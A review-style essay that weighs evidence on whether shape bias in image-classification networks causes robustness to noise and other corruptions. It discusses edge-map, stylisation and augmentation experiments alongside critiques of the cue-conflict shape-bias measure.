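Stylising removes texture but does not directly reward the use of shape, according to Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*. Their method, ELEAS, does so as follows:

1. Turn one training picture into an edge map.
2. Cut another picture into a grid of 2 by 2 patches and shuffle them.
3. Blend the two, with an average weight of 0.2 for the edge map and 0.8 for the shuffled picture.
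4. Train the network to name the object in the edge map.

In half of the images in each training batch, the network has to find a faint outline among distracting textures and broken edges. The other half are ordinary photographs.

ELEAS reduced the mean corruption error of ResNet-50 from 75.0 to 58.5 and that of ResNet-152 from 67.2 to 53.0, with slightly better accuracy on clean pictures. These gains are larger than those from stylised training. But shape bias rose only slightly, from 19.8% to 23.5% for ResNet-50 and from 21.7% to 27.9% for ResNet-152. Tripathi and colleagues think the shape-bias score favours networks trained on stylised images, and prefer the measure from *Shape or Texture*. By that measure, the share of ResNet-152's internal numbers that encode shape rose from 18.0% to 22.8%.

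Tripathi and colleagues credit the robustness to the increased share of shape-encoding numbers because the two measures rise together across their models. This is again a correlation, and it doesn't hold between architectures. A large vision transformer without ELEAS had a smaller share of shape-encoding numbers (21.6%) than the ELEAS-trained ResNet-152 but a far lower corruption error (33.1). ELEAS also trains the network to find a weak signal in clutter, which might help with noise whatever the signal is. Training on faint whole photographs instead of faint edge maps would test this, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report such a control.

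The tests covered noise only as part of the ImageNet-C total, and compared two networks with people on the Tübingen distortions. The networks were more robust than people on many of these distortions, but the results don't show whether shape is the reason for that robustness.

A method that promotes shape bias without altering the training images would avoid the problem of added variety. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) modify max-pooling, the step in which a convolutional network keeps only the largest value from each small neighbourhood. They space out the positions being compared, so that each result covers a wider area, and retrain only the last layer.

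Accuracy rose slightly on silhouettes (92.9% to 93.4%) and traffic signs (84.7% to 86.4%). It fell slightly on sketches and anime faces, and dropped from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret these results as a shift towards shape, but they did not measure shape bias on cue-conflict images. The lower accuracy on sketches also suggests that the change may simply disturb a network whose other weights stay fixed. They did not test noisy images or human participants, so they have not shown that the method improves robustness to corruptions.

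*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide the training of an image classifier in two ways. Explicit guidance uses the language model to measure how similar short descriptions of the classes are. The image network then learns the labels and also learns to make its responses to two pictures as similar as the descriptions of their classes. Implicit guidance passes the image network's output through a fixed block of a language model before the final classification.

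Both versions shifted answers towards shape on cue-conflict images and, on stylised images, did better than ordinary training. Gowda and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10. Explicit guidance helped at every attack strength, while implicit guidance reduced accuracy under weak attacks but gave the best results under strong ones. They did not test noise or other common corruptions, or compare their networks with people. Testing these networks on noise would be a useful check on the shape hypothesis because neither version restyles the images.

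## Experiments that vary shape bias and robustness separately

Training on stylised images both raises shape bias and adds variety to the training data, so it can't show which of the two makes a network robust. Mummadi and colleagues separated them by training some networks on images with contours but no stylisation, and others on heavily stylised images that kept much of their natural texture.

### Contours, paint and both

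They used 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, among them African elephants, teapots and pretzels, with 25,784 training pictures and 1,000 validation pictures. Their main network was ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. A separate network, trained to find contours, turned each photograph into an edge map, and the researchers then made every pixel of the map either black or white. They prepared four kinds of altered picture:

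- stylised images, made in the same way as Stylized-ImageNet
- edge maps
- stylised edges, which are edge maps repainted in the style of paintings, so that they have contours and paint but no natural texture
- superpositions, which blend a stylised edge map and the original photograph in equal parts

Training had two stages:

1. The network went through the altered pictures 75 times.
2. It then trained on altered and ordinary pictures together, in equal numbers, for another 75 rounds. The first layer of filters stayed fixed, which preserved more of the shape bias. Errors on edge maps, plain or stylised, counted for only a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a larger weight reduced accuracy on photographs.

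Another network was trained on edge maps in the first stage and on stylised and ordinary pictures in the second. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. That makes them easier to compare than the networks of Geirhos and colleagues, whose clean accuracies differed widely.

Only 100 of the cue-conflict images have both a shape and a texture from the 20 classes. Mummadi and colleagues counted how often each network named the shape and how often the texture. They also measured average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at all five severities:

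| Training pictures | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Mean corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 39 | 64.69% |
| Stylised | 34 | 2 | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.01% |
| Stylised edges | 55 | 6 | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylised | 62 | 5 | 71.55% |
| Stylised edges over photographs | 22 | 13 | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell by almost three percentage points. The most robust network, trained on superpositions, gave fewer shape answers than any other network except the ordinary one. The four networks whose training included style transfer averaged 75.0% accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 63.4% for the other two. Among those four, the more shape answers a network gave, the less robust it was.

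Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising images works as strong data augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. The training images that helped most varied a lot in appearance but still resembled photographs. Styles taken from other photographs in the same 20 classes worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

### How much weight the six rows can bear

The usual correlation coefficient, r, puts a number on the link between shape answers, x, and corruption accuracy, y:

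r = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) ÷ √(Σ(x − mean x)² · Σ(y − mean y)²)

The means are 38.3 shape answers and 71.1% accuracy. For the ordinary network, the product in the numerator is (11 − 38.3) · (64.69 − 71.1), or about +175. For the superposition network it is about −128. All six products add up to −28.7, and the two sums of squares are 1,929 and 229, so

r = −28.7 ÷ √(1,929 · 229) ≈ −0.04

That is as close to no correlation as six networks could be expected to give, but with so few networks, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and +0.8 would be compatible with this result.

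The correlation coefficient also depends on how one scores shape. Mummadi and colleagues counted shape answers, whereas the standard shape bias divides that number by the total of shape and texture answers. By the standard measure, the edge-map network has a shape bias of 46 ÷ 61, or 75%, and the stylised network 34 ÷ 36, or 94%. Switching to this measure reverses the order of the two networks and changes the correlation over the six rows to +0.41.

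A different test supports the original order. Mummadi and colleagues cut photographs into a 4-by-4 grid of patches and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but leaves the texture within each patch. Accuracy dropped to 36% for the stylised network and 28% for the edge-map network, so the edge-map network depended more on layout. The comparison with the ordinary network doesn't depend on this test, because edge maps also raised the shape bias on the standard score, from 22% to 75%, without making the network more robust on average.

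The edge-map network also had style randomisation and the ordinary network in the table apparently did not, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of edge maps. Style randomisation replaces the mean and spread of each feature map inside the network with random numbers while the network trains on photographs. On a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images, style randomisation alone raised the ordinary network's shape answers from 63 to 86, so edge maps account for most but not all of the increase. Because style randomisation is a form of augmentation, any effect it had on corrupted pictures should have helped the edge-map network, which makes the lack of improvement more striking.

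Mummadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other networks. Each cell gives the number of shape answers on those 400 images, followed by mean corruption accuracy:

| Network | Ordinary | Edge maps | Stylised | Edge maps, then stylised | Superpositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, different normalisation | 58; 57.8% | 128; 50.8% | 151; 72.9% | 169; 67.5% | 91; 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 65; 58.0% | 164; 52.2% | 141; 78.2% | 209; 72.3% | 102; 78.1% |
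| DenseNet121 | 55; 62.7% | 167; 60.2% | 154; 80.3% | 219; 77.7% | 118; 79.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90; 56.5% | 160; 56.0% | 189; 72.2% | 212; 69.0% | 138; 70.0% |

The correlations in these four sets are +0.29, +0.11, +0.34 and +0.58 (the last two include two further training conditions). They are all positive, so the near-zero figure from the main experiment is partly luck. The direct contrasts are much more consistent. In every network, edge maps increased shape answers and reduced robustness, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. Training on edge maps before stylised images always gave more shape answers and lower accuracy on corrupted pictures than training on stylised images throughout.

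The same happened with 200 ImageNet classes. Stylised training gave 273 shape answers out of 880 and 52.4% accuracy on corrupted images. Starting with edge maps gave more shape answers (337) but lower accuracy (47.7%). Ordinary training gave 90 shape answers and 35.8% accuracy.

However, the network that started with edge maps trained for only half as many rounds on stylised pictures, and its first layer didn't change after the edge-map training. It may have lost robustness because it trained less on varied pictures, which would fit the augmentation account but wouldn't show that shape bias harms robustness.

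The two further conditions for DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 isolate the effect of stylisation. One of them blended photographs with plain edge maps instead of the stylised edge maps used in the superpositions. Accuracy on corrupted pictures was 65.0% with plain edges and 79.0% with stylised edges for DenseNet121, and 60.3% and 70.0% for MobileNetV2. Shape answers also rose with stylised edges, so this comparison alone fits either explanation, but it shows that adding contours to photographs achieves little without variation in style.

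### Features the network already has

Ordinary networks may already contain what they need for corrupted pictures. A normalisation layer rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. Mummadi and colleagues froze everything else in a trained network and retuned only these two numbers per feature. They did this separately for each corruption, and once for stylised images:

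| Test of the ordinary network | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 77.3% |
| Frost | 66.6% | 81.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Shape answers on cue-conflict images (of 400) | 63 | 130 |

The filters did not change, so they must already have responded to something useful in noisy and blurred pictures. Mummadi and colleagues infer that ordinary training produces robust features and shape features but gives them little weight. Each network was retuned on the same corruption it was tested on, so its improvement isn't robustness in the strict sense. Robustness and shape answers also increased under different retunings, so the results don't show that the same features are responsible for both.

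In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith froze ordinary networks and trained a simple classifier on the last convolutional layer to identify the shape in cue-conflict images. It was right 77.9% of the time for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With AlexNet, it identified shape more accurately than texture (65.6%), although AlexNet's own answers favour texture. Much of the shape information is therefore present in the network but not used in its final decision.

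The evidence on robust features comes from *Suppress and Diversify*, in which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each feature of an ordinary ResNet18 changes when a corruption is added, relative to the change in the picture itself. They then kept only the steadier half of the first stage's features, set the rest to zero, and trained a new final layer on clean pictures. This network lost less accuracy on corrupted pictures than one that kept the less steady half. Steady features were scarcer in deeper layers.

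Yang and colleagues defined a robust feature by its steadiness alone, so such a feature could encode a contour, a colour or a coarse texture. A network could thus become more robust by giving more weight to steady features of any kind, some of which might happen to encode shape.

### Are edge maps a fair test of shape?

The main experiment is small. It used only 100 cue-conflict images, so a count of 46 has a margin of error of about ten either way, and it used 20 classes rather than 1,000. Having so few classes should, if anything, have favoured shape, because telling an elephant from a teapot doesn't require skin texture.

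A more serious problem is that edge maps capture only part of an object's shape. They leave out the shading that conveys three-dimensional form, and noise can break up real edges and create false ones. A network that relies on thin lines might therefore fail on noisy images even if relying on shape more broadly would help. Golpayegani and colleagues object that edges alone convey little useful shape when part of the object is hidden. They are mistaken, however, in criticising Mummadi and colleagues for testing few corruptions and, apart from frost, none that are common in nature. The averages Mummadi and colleagues report cover all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, including snow and fog.

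The results for single corruptions only partly support the objection about false edges. The edge-map network did worse than the ordinary network on frost (61.0% against 66.6%) and pixelation (70.9% against 78.5%), which cover the picture with sharp borders that belong to no object. But it did about equally well on blur and better on speckle noise (67.8% against 61.3%). The strong form of the shape hypothesis may therefore be partly right for speckle noise, unless the improvement came from style randomisation.

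A newer experiment on the full ImageNet dataset suggests the opposite about noise. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained ResNet-34 networks on photographs and also trained each network to imitate the answers of a teacher network that had received a different version of the same photographs. This makes the student network rely more on shape without showing it any repainted or noisy pictures.

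One teacher had learned from edge maps. Another had learned from recordings by an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so picks up mostly contours. Kihara and colleagues compared the students with networks trained in more familiar ways:

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under very fine noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 73.9% | 44.3% |
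| Edge-map teacher | 27.0% | 71.1% | 35.6% |
| Event-camera teacher | 37.5% | 69.7% | 57.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8% | 74.4% | 58.2% |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 42.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

The edge-map teacher raised its student's shape bias and its accuracy on sketches (27.9% against 23.7%), but made it much less accurate under fine noise. Noise training raised shape bias by about the same amount and improved accuracy under fine noise by 14 points. The event-camera student better supports the shape hypothesis, since its shape bias and robustness both rose even though it was not trained on noisy images.

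Kihara and colleagues also tried a teacher that learned from the difference between two slightly shifted grey copies of a photograph. Its student handled fine noise even better than the event-camera student but recognised fewer sketches than the ordinary network. A network can evidently resist fine noise without being better at recognising outlines.

Shape bias and accuracy under fine noise have a correlation of +0.54 across the seven networks for which Kihara and colleagues report both. This fits quite well with the weak form of the hypothesis, that the two tend to rise together, but the edge-map student is a clear exception to the strong form.

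### Thirty-nine augmentations

Golpayegani and colleagues examined whether augmentations that raised shape bias also improved robustness, without trying to control shape bias itself. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, such as darkening, rotation, blur and simulated weather, and another with no augmentation. They then tested all 40 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures from the Tübingen group.

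Twelve of the sets form a noise group of digital degradations, which includes blur as well as noise. The other five form a style group of sketches, edge-filtered pictures, silhouettes, stylised images and the cue-conflict images.

As shape bias rose, accuracy tended to rise on the style group and fall on the noise group. If shape bias caused general robustness, accuracy on the noise group should have risen too. Golpayegani and colleagues advise researchers to aim for robustness directly rather than through shape bias.

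The downward trend on noise is limited evidence because it is a quadratic curve fitted to results from one trained network per augmentation, with no measure of how closely the points follow it. Retraining a network from different random initial weights can easily change its accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point, and several of the best augmentations differ by no more than that (42.98%, 42.79% and 42.60% on average over all the tests).

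The rise on the style group is partly a result of how the tests are designed. One of the five uses the same cue-conflict images that measure shape bias, and counts the shape as the right answer. Silhouettes and edge-filtered pictures also contain almost no texture, so a link between shape bias and results on them is expected almost by definition.

The augmentations that helped most had no obvious connection with shape. Darkening the pictures helped most, followed by distorting the picture grid and shifting the picture sideways. Grid distortion raised accuracy on the noise group from 43.0% to 48.7%, but on the style group only from 28.9% to 29.3%. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose, from 89% to 95%, so some of this robustness may come from better training overall. Each augmented training set was twice as large as the one without augmentation, which gives the augmented networks an advantage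 over the baseline but not over each other.

### Cause and common cause

Under the strong form of the shape hypothesis, training increases shape bias, which in turn increases robustness. Under the common-cause explanation, training affects shape bias and robustness separately, so they can rise together without one causing the other.

Training on varied pictures could raise both shape bias and robustness, by making texture a poor clue and by giving the network practice at ignoring changes in appearance. Edge maps remove texture but provide no such practice, which would explain why they raise shape bias and leave robustness about the same.

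Hermann and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this account. They applied one augmentation at a time to half of the training pictures of a ResNet-50 and measured its shape bias:

| Augmentation | Shape bias | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| Covering part of the picture | 21.4% | 76.9% |
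| Sobel filter, which emphasises edges | 24.8% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 75.6% |

Gaussian noise raised shape bias more than any other augmentation in the list, including the filter that emphasises edges. Training on noise also makes networks robust to it, so shape bias and noise robustness would both rise even if the network had only learned to handle noise and had lost its fine texture cues in the process.

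The effects of the augmentations add up. With colour distortion, blur and noise together, shape bias reached 36.1%. Gentler cropping, stronger augmentation and longer training raised it to 62.2% without any stylised images. However, accuracy on clean pictures fell to 71.1%. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, and most of that gain came before the cropping changed.

Cropping changes shape bias without adding noise or new colours. In standard training, a network receives random crops that may cover as little as 8% of the picture, so a crop often shows part of an object's surface but not its whole outline. When Hermann and colleagues used a fixed central crop instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and its accuracy on clean images fell by six points. They tested their networks on sketches and stylised images but not on noise. Testing the centre-cropped networks on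 noise would be a fairer trial of the strong form than edge maps are, but it would have to account for their lower clean accuracy.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

If the common-cause explanation is right, the link between shape bias and robustness should depend on the kind of training. It should be positive among networks trained with varied augmentations, which affect both, and weak or absent elsewhere. We can check this with the 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper collected, because all are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and differ only in how they were trained. Earlier comparisons often mixed architectures, which also affect both measures.

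A few of the networks show how far the two can come apart. The last column divides accuracy on ImageNet-C by accuracy on clean pictures:

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 54% |
| Improved general recipe (PyTorch, second version) | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 62% |
| Noise | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 66% |
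| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 79% |
| Adversarial, strongest version | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 53% |

The improved recipe made the network substantially more robust while its shape bias fell slightly, so an improvement of this size does not require a higher shape bias. In the main experiment by Mummadi and colleagues, every robust network gave at least twice as many shape answers as the ordinary one. Their results alone therefore left open the possibility that robustness requires a modest increase in shape bias and that any further increase makes no difference.

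By contrast, adversarial training more than tripled the network's shape bias but hardly changed the share of accuracy it kept on corrupted pictures. That share also hardly changed in the four networks trained with milder versions of the same type of attack, which have shape biases from 37% to 62% and keep between 53% and 54% of their accuracy.

The most robust network in the collection was trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through altered image-processing networks. It also had a high shape bias. Among the 12 networks trained with augmentations, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-C is about +0.60, as the common-cause explanation predicts. But among all 33 networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and robustness. They found a moderate one only for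 tests with sketches, cartoons and similar pictures, much as Golpayegani and colleagues did with their style group.

In this collection, shape bias did predict accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures well, with accuracy falling as shape bias rose. Gavrikov and Keuper don't claim that shape bias causes this drop, and the networks with the highest shape bias mostly had adversarial or stylised training, which lowers accuracy on such pictures for other reasons.

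Subramanian and colleagues had suggested that networks with narrower spatial-frequency channels might be more robust. When they fixed the architecture and measured the channels more carefully, networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on both clean and corrupted pictures. However, there were many outliers, and part of the trend came from adversarially trained networks. The centre of the channel did not predict accuracy on either kind of picture.

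Networks that could recognise a few pictures from very fine detail alone tended to be more robust to corruptions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine detail makes networks fragile. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of these biases alone explains how well a network generalises, though some may be useful in combination.

*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) still proposes increasing shape bias to make networks more robust to corruptions, and cites the stylised networks in support. Some measures of shape use also track robustness better than the standard score does. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) scores networks on pictures that isolate particular cues, instead of setting shape against texture in one picture, and reports strong rank correlations between such scores and robustness to corruptions.

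These are also correlations across trained networks, so a common cause could explain them. But they raise the possibility that the cue-conflict score is a poor measure of how well a network uses shape, which is what the strong form is about. If so, some experiments that seem to count against the strong form may have changed the score without changing how well the network uses shape.

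## Whether the shape-bias score measures the use of shape

Most of the evidence about whether networks rely on shape comes from one set of 1,280 cue-conflict images and one ratio, the shape-bias score. If either is flawed, a training method's effect on the score may not match its effect on the network's use of shape.

### What people and networks recognise in the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos and colleagues:

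- The texture cues carry shape. Style transfer copies colours, bits of contour and parts of objects along with the surface pattern, so a "texture" answer may be a response to a fragment of shape.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools its features over the whole picture, so the texture contributes from many more places than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons drawn as silhouettes, which may have steered unsure volunteers towards shape.

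Leaked shape and textured backgrounds would exaggerate the texture bias of networks, and the icons would exaggerate the shape bias of people.

Kim and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The volunteers got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures, and they agreed much less on textures (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on shapes (0.73). People's shape bias of 96% is therefore probably due in part to textures they could not identify. In some images, though, the shape is harder to recognize than the texture. For example, a keyboard filled with elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard.

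Even a network's shape answers may be weak evidence that it uses outlines. Kim and colleagues found that networks recognised shapes in cue-conflict images mostly for the classes they also recognised in edge drawings, not for those they recognised in silhouettes.

The scoring also limits networks to the sixteen categories. If a network's top two answers are rabbit and cat, and rabbit is not on the list, the score counts its answer as "cat". Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the top answer from all 1,000 classes matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. On these averages, shape bias would be 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the short list. One advantage of the short list is that people also had to choose from sixteen categories.

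### Suppressing one cue at a time

A network may follow texture when shape and texture conflict, yet still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance on each cue rather than preference between cues. They suppressed one kind of information and calculated what share of its normal accuracy each observer kept.

They altered 800 photographs from sixteen categories in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape, and using a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, reduces texture. Conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, and chose from written category names instead of icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

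| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 did almost as well with reduced texture as with disrupted global shape, but it lost most of its accuracy when the image pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training, with longer schedules and stronger augmentation, more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept on the small pieces. EfficientNet also had an elaborate training recipe but kept only 24% of its accuracy, so such recipes don't always help.

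Two details make the 28% and the 62% harder to interpret. First, shuffling creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. When Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto intact photographs, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 7% for the full shuffle. The edges alone can therefore do a lot of damage, though much less than shuffling. Second, the modern recipe included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so the network trained with it had practice with cut-up pictures.

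### Local and global shape

Global shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the contours within a small region, such as an eye or the handle of a mug. When an image is cut into a 3-by-3 grid, each piece is about 75 pixels wide and may contain a dog's whole face. In a 6-by-6 grid, the pieces are about 37 pixels wide, and few parts of a large object stay whole.

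People kept 97% of their accuracy on the large pieces, but they may still use global shape when it is available. Suppressing a cue shows whether an observer needs it, and photographs contain several sufficient cues, so an observer who loses one can use another.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object and showed them to VGG-19 without restricting its answers to a short list. The network's first answer matched the shape for only five of them, and the right shape ranked 209th on average among the classes. It relied on shape more for manufactured objects than for animals.

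In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) test the use of global shape more directly. They use pairs of pictures that show different objects but are built from the same pieces, so the pictures differ only in how the pieces are arranged. BagNets, which can't relate one small patch to another, scored near chance, as they should on a test of global shape. Other networks did much worse when the researchers let each patch exchange information only with nearby patches.

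The distinction matters for noise because the original argument was about outlines, which remain visible when noise hides fine detail. Small contours are fine detail too, and white noise hides them almost as easily as it hides textures such as fur. If Burgert and colleagues are right, "texture bias" is the wrong name for what ordinary networks do, but the networks' reliance on small local features would still explain why white noise harms them so much.

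### Were the two cues damaged equally?

In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the bilateral filter removed about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and measured how far apart the sixteen categories lay, relative to the spread within each category. The damage done by an alteration is then:

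damage = 1 − separability of altered pictures ÷ separability of clean pictures

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to suppress shape, each at many strengths. They measured damage as the fraction of separability lost, so a drop from 2.0 to 1.5 is a damage of 0.25. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

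This reversal may come more from the choice of alterations than from the matching. At one pair of settings that Jiang and colleagues did not match, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under warping (72%), and so did three of the other four networks. Warping bends contours but leaves small parts recognisable, while shuffling cuts through them. Blur weakens contours as well as texture. The damage measure also has a weakness, because it fits up to 512 components to only 800 pictures. It may therefore register any departure from those exact pictures as damage, even if the category is still obvious.

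Blur is also one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. If blur harms a network, the network will score as both reliant on texture and fragile, so this measure can't independently test whether texture reliance causes fragility.

### A separate score for each cue

Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise when a network has only become worse at texture, with no improvement at shape.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture has only one cue. It has ten classes that people know mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten known mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. Each class has 300 source photographs. For a shape picture, a program separates the object from its background, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture picture, it cuts patches of several sizes from inside the object and rearranges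 them. Sixty-six volunteers identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, and agreement on the textures was much better than before (a kappa of 0.80).

The new measure gives partial credit when the right class is not the network's first answer:

sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the right class among all 1,000)

If the right class ranks 1st, 2nd, 10th and 100th on four pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01) ÷ 4, or about 0.40. Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for shape and texture.

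Several conclusions changed. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture, so it no longer appears to prefer texture. All twelve adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to texture than the ordinary one, and nine were also less sensitive to shape, even though adversarial training had seemed to raise shape bias on cue-conflict images more than methods designed to do so.

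Kim and colleagues also deliberately damaged networks by storing their numbers with fewer and fewer bits. Accuracy and both sensitivities fell, but the cue-conflict score rose. A network can therefore look more like a human on the cue-conflict score when it is only getting worse.

The old score was also inconsistently related to accuracy on ordinary photographs. Higher shape bias went with lower accuracy among ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, but with higher accuracy among different architectures. With the new measure, the ResNet-50 models that were more sensitive to either cue tended to be more accurate.

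The new measure has problems too. Kim and colleagues judge it partly by whether it gives the results they expected, such as a higher shape preference after stylised training, so those results are weak evidence that it is right. When they used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the effect of stylised training disappeared and adversarial training had a significant effect again. The measure's shape pictures are white line drawings and leave out shading, like the edge maps of Mummadi and colleagues.

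### Textures on three-dimensional models

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict without using style transfer. They took 3D models of 100 objects from ten categories, including elephants, mugs and helmets, and rendered each from 12 directions with each of 100 textures. In the resulting 120,000 pictures, the texture covers only the object, and the object's shading is preserved. A second set of the same size shows flat silhouettes filled with the same textures.

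They tested three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers. With shading, all five classified the images by shape more often than by texture, and with flat silhouettes four of them still did. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 69% with shading and 56% without, compared with 22% on the original cue-conflict images. The score evidently depends at least as much on the test pictures as on the network. Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures raised the score by only two or three points in these tests.

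The networks could score above 50% without recognising shapes well. On flat silhouettes, they named the shape in 35% of pictures and the texture in 27%. The 125 volunteers identified 87% of the shapes when told to ignore the texture, which is more than the networks' shape and texture answers combined. The volunteers pressed keys and saw no silhouette icons, so icons can't explain why people do so well with shape. But the volunteers identified only 56% of the textures, which suggests that these textures were weak cues and that clearer ones would have made the networks look less reliant on shape.

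Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% when they saw objects from unusual angles, but made no difference from typical angles, where they scored 95% with or without it. The networks gained more from shading on typical views (12 points) than on unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern.

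They then retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on the shaded pictures, and its accuracy on shape rose from 62% to 98%. The earlier layers must already have carried the necessary information. The training and test pictures showed the same 100 models, though, so the network may have learned those particular objects.

### The case that texture bias is built in

Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that training cannot solve the problem. His position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, holds that convolutional networks without feedback are texture-biased because of their design. Convolution combines neighbouring pixels, and pooling then discards the exact positions of features, which an observer needs to judge an object's overall form. Kayyam argues that augmentation changes a network's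 answers but not this mechanism, so the bias returns when the pictures change, and that apparent shape bias is only a response to local fragments.

Kayyam thinks both earlier kinds of test are confounded. Textured backgrounds confound the cue-conflict tests, and the information that remains after suppression confounds the suppression tests. He trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel images of either a striped square or a dotted circle, so that shape or texture alone was enough to tell them apart. When he swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two kinds of test agreed.

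The experiment is better evidence for a texture preference than for Kayyam's explanation of it. One of his networks had no convolution, and it too did better with texture than with shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks designed to resemble the human visual system and networks with attention had about as much texture bias as ordinary ones. Training data matters a great deal. The same ResNet-50 design relied much more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained it on aerial and satellite pictures, and more on colour when they trained it on medical pictures.

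Architecture limits how much shape a network can use. Kim and colleagues found that shape sensitivity rose steadily with the size of a convolutional network's receptive field (a rank correlation of 0.94), from 0.05 for a BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels to between 0.5 and 0.7 for most of the deeper networks. Training also matters, since the best recipe raised ResNet-50's score from 0.56 to 0.85, about half the difference between the BagNet and most of the deeper networks. Kayyam's structural fix, a network in which few units are active at once, used shape more on the squares and circles but not on textured digits or clothes.

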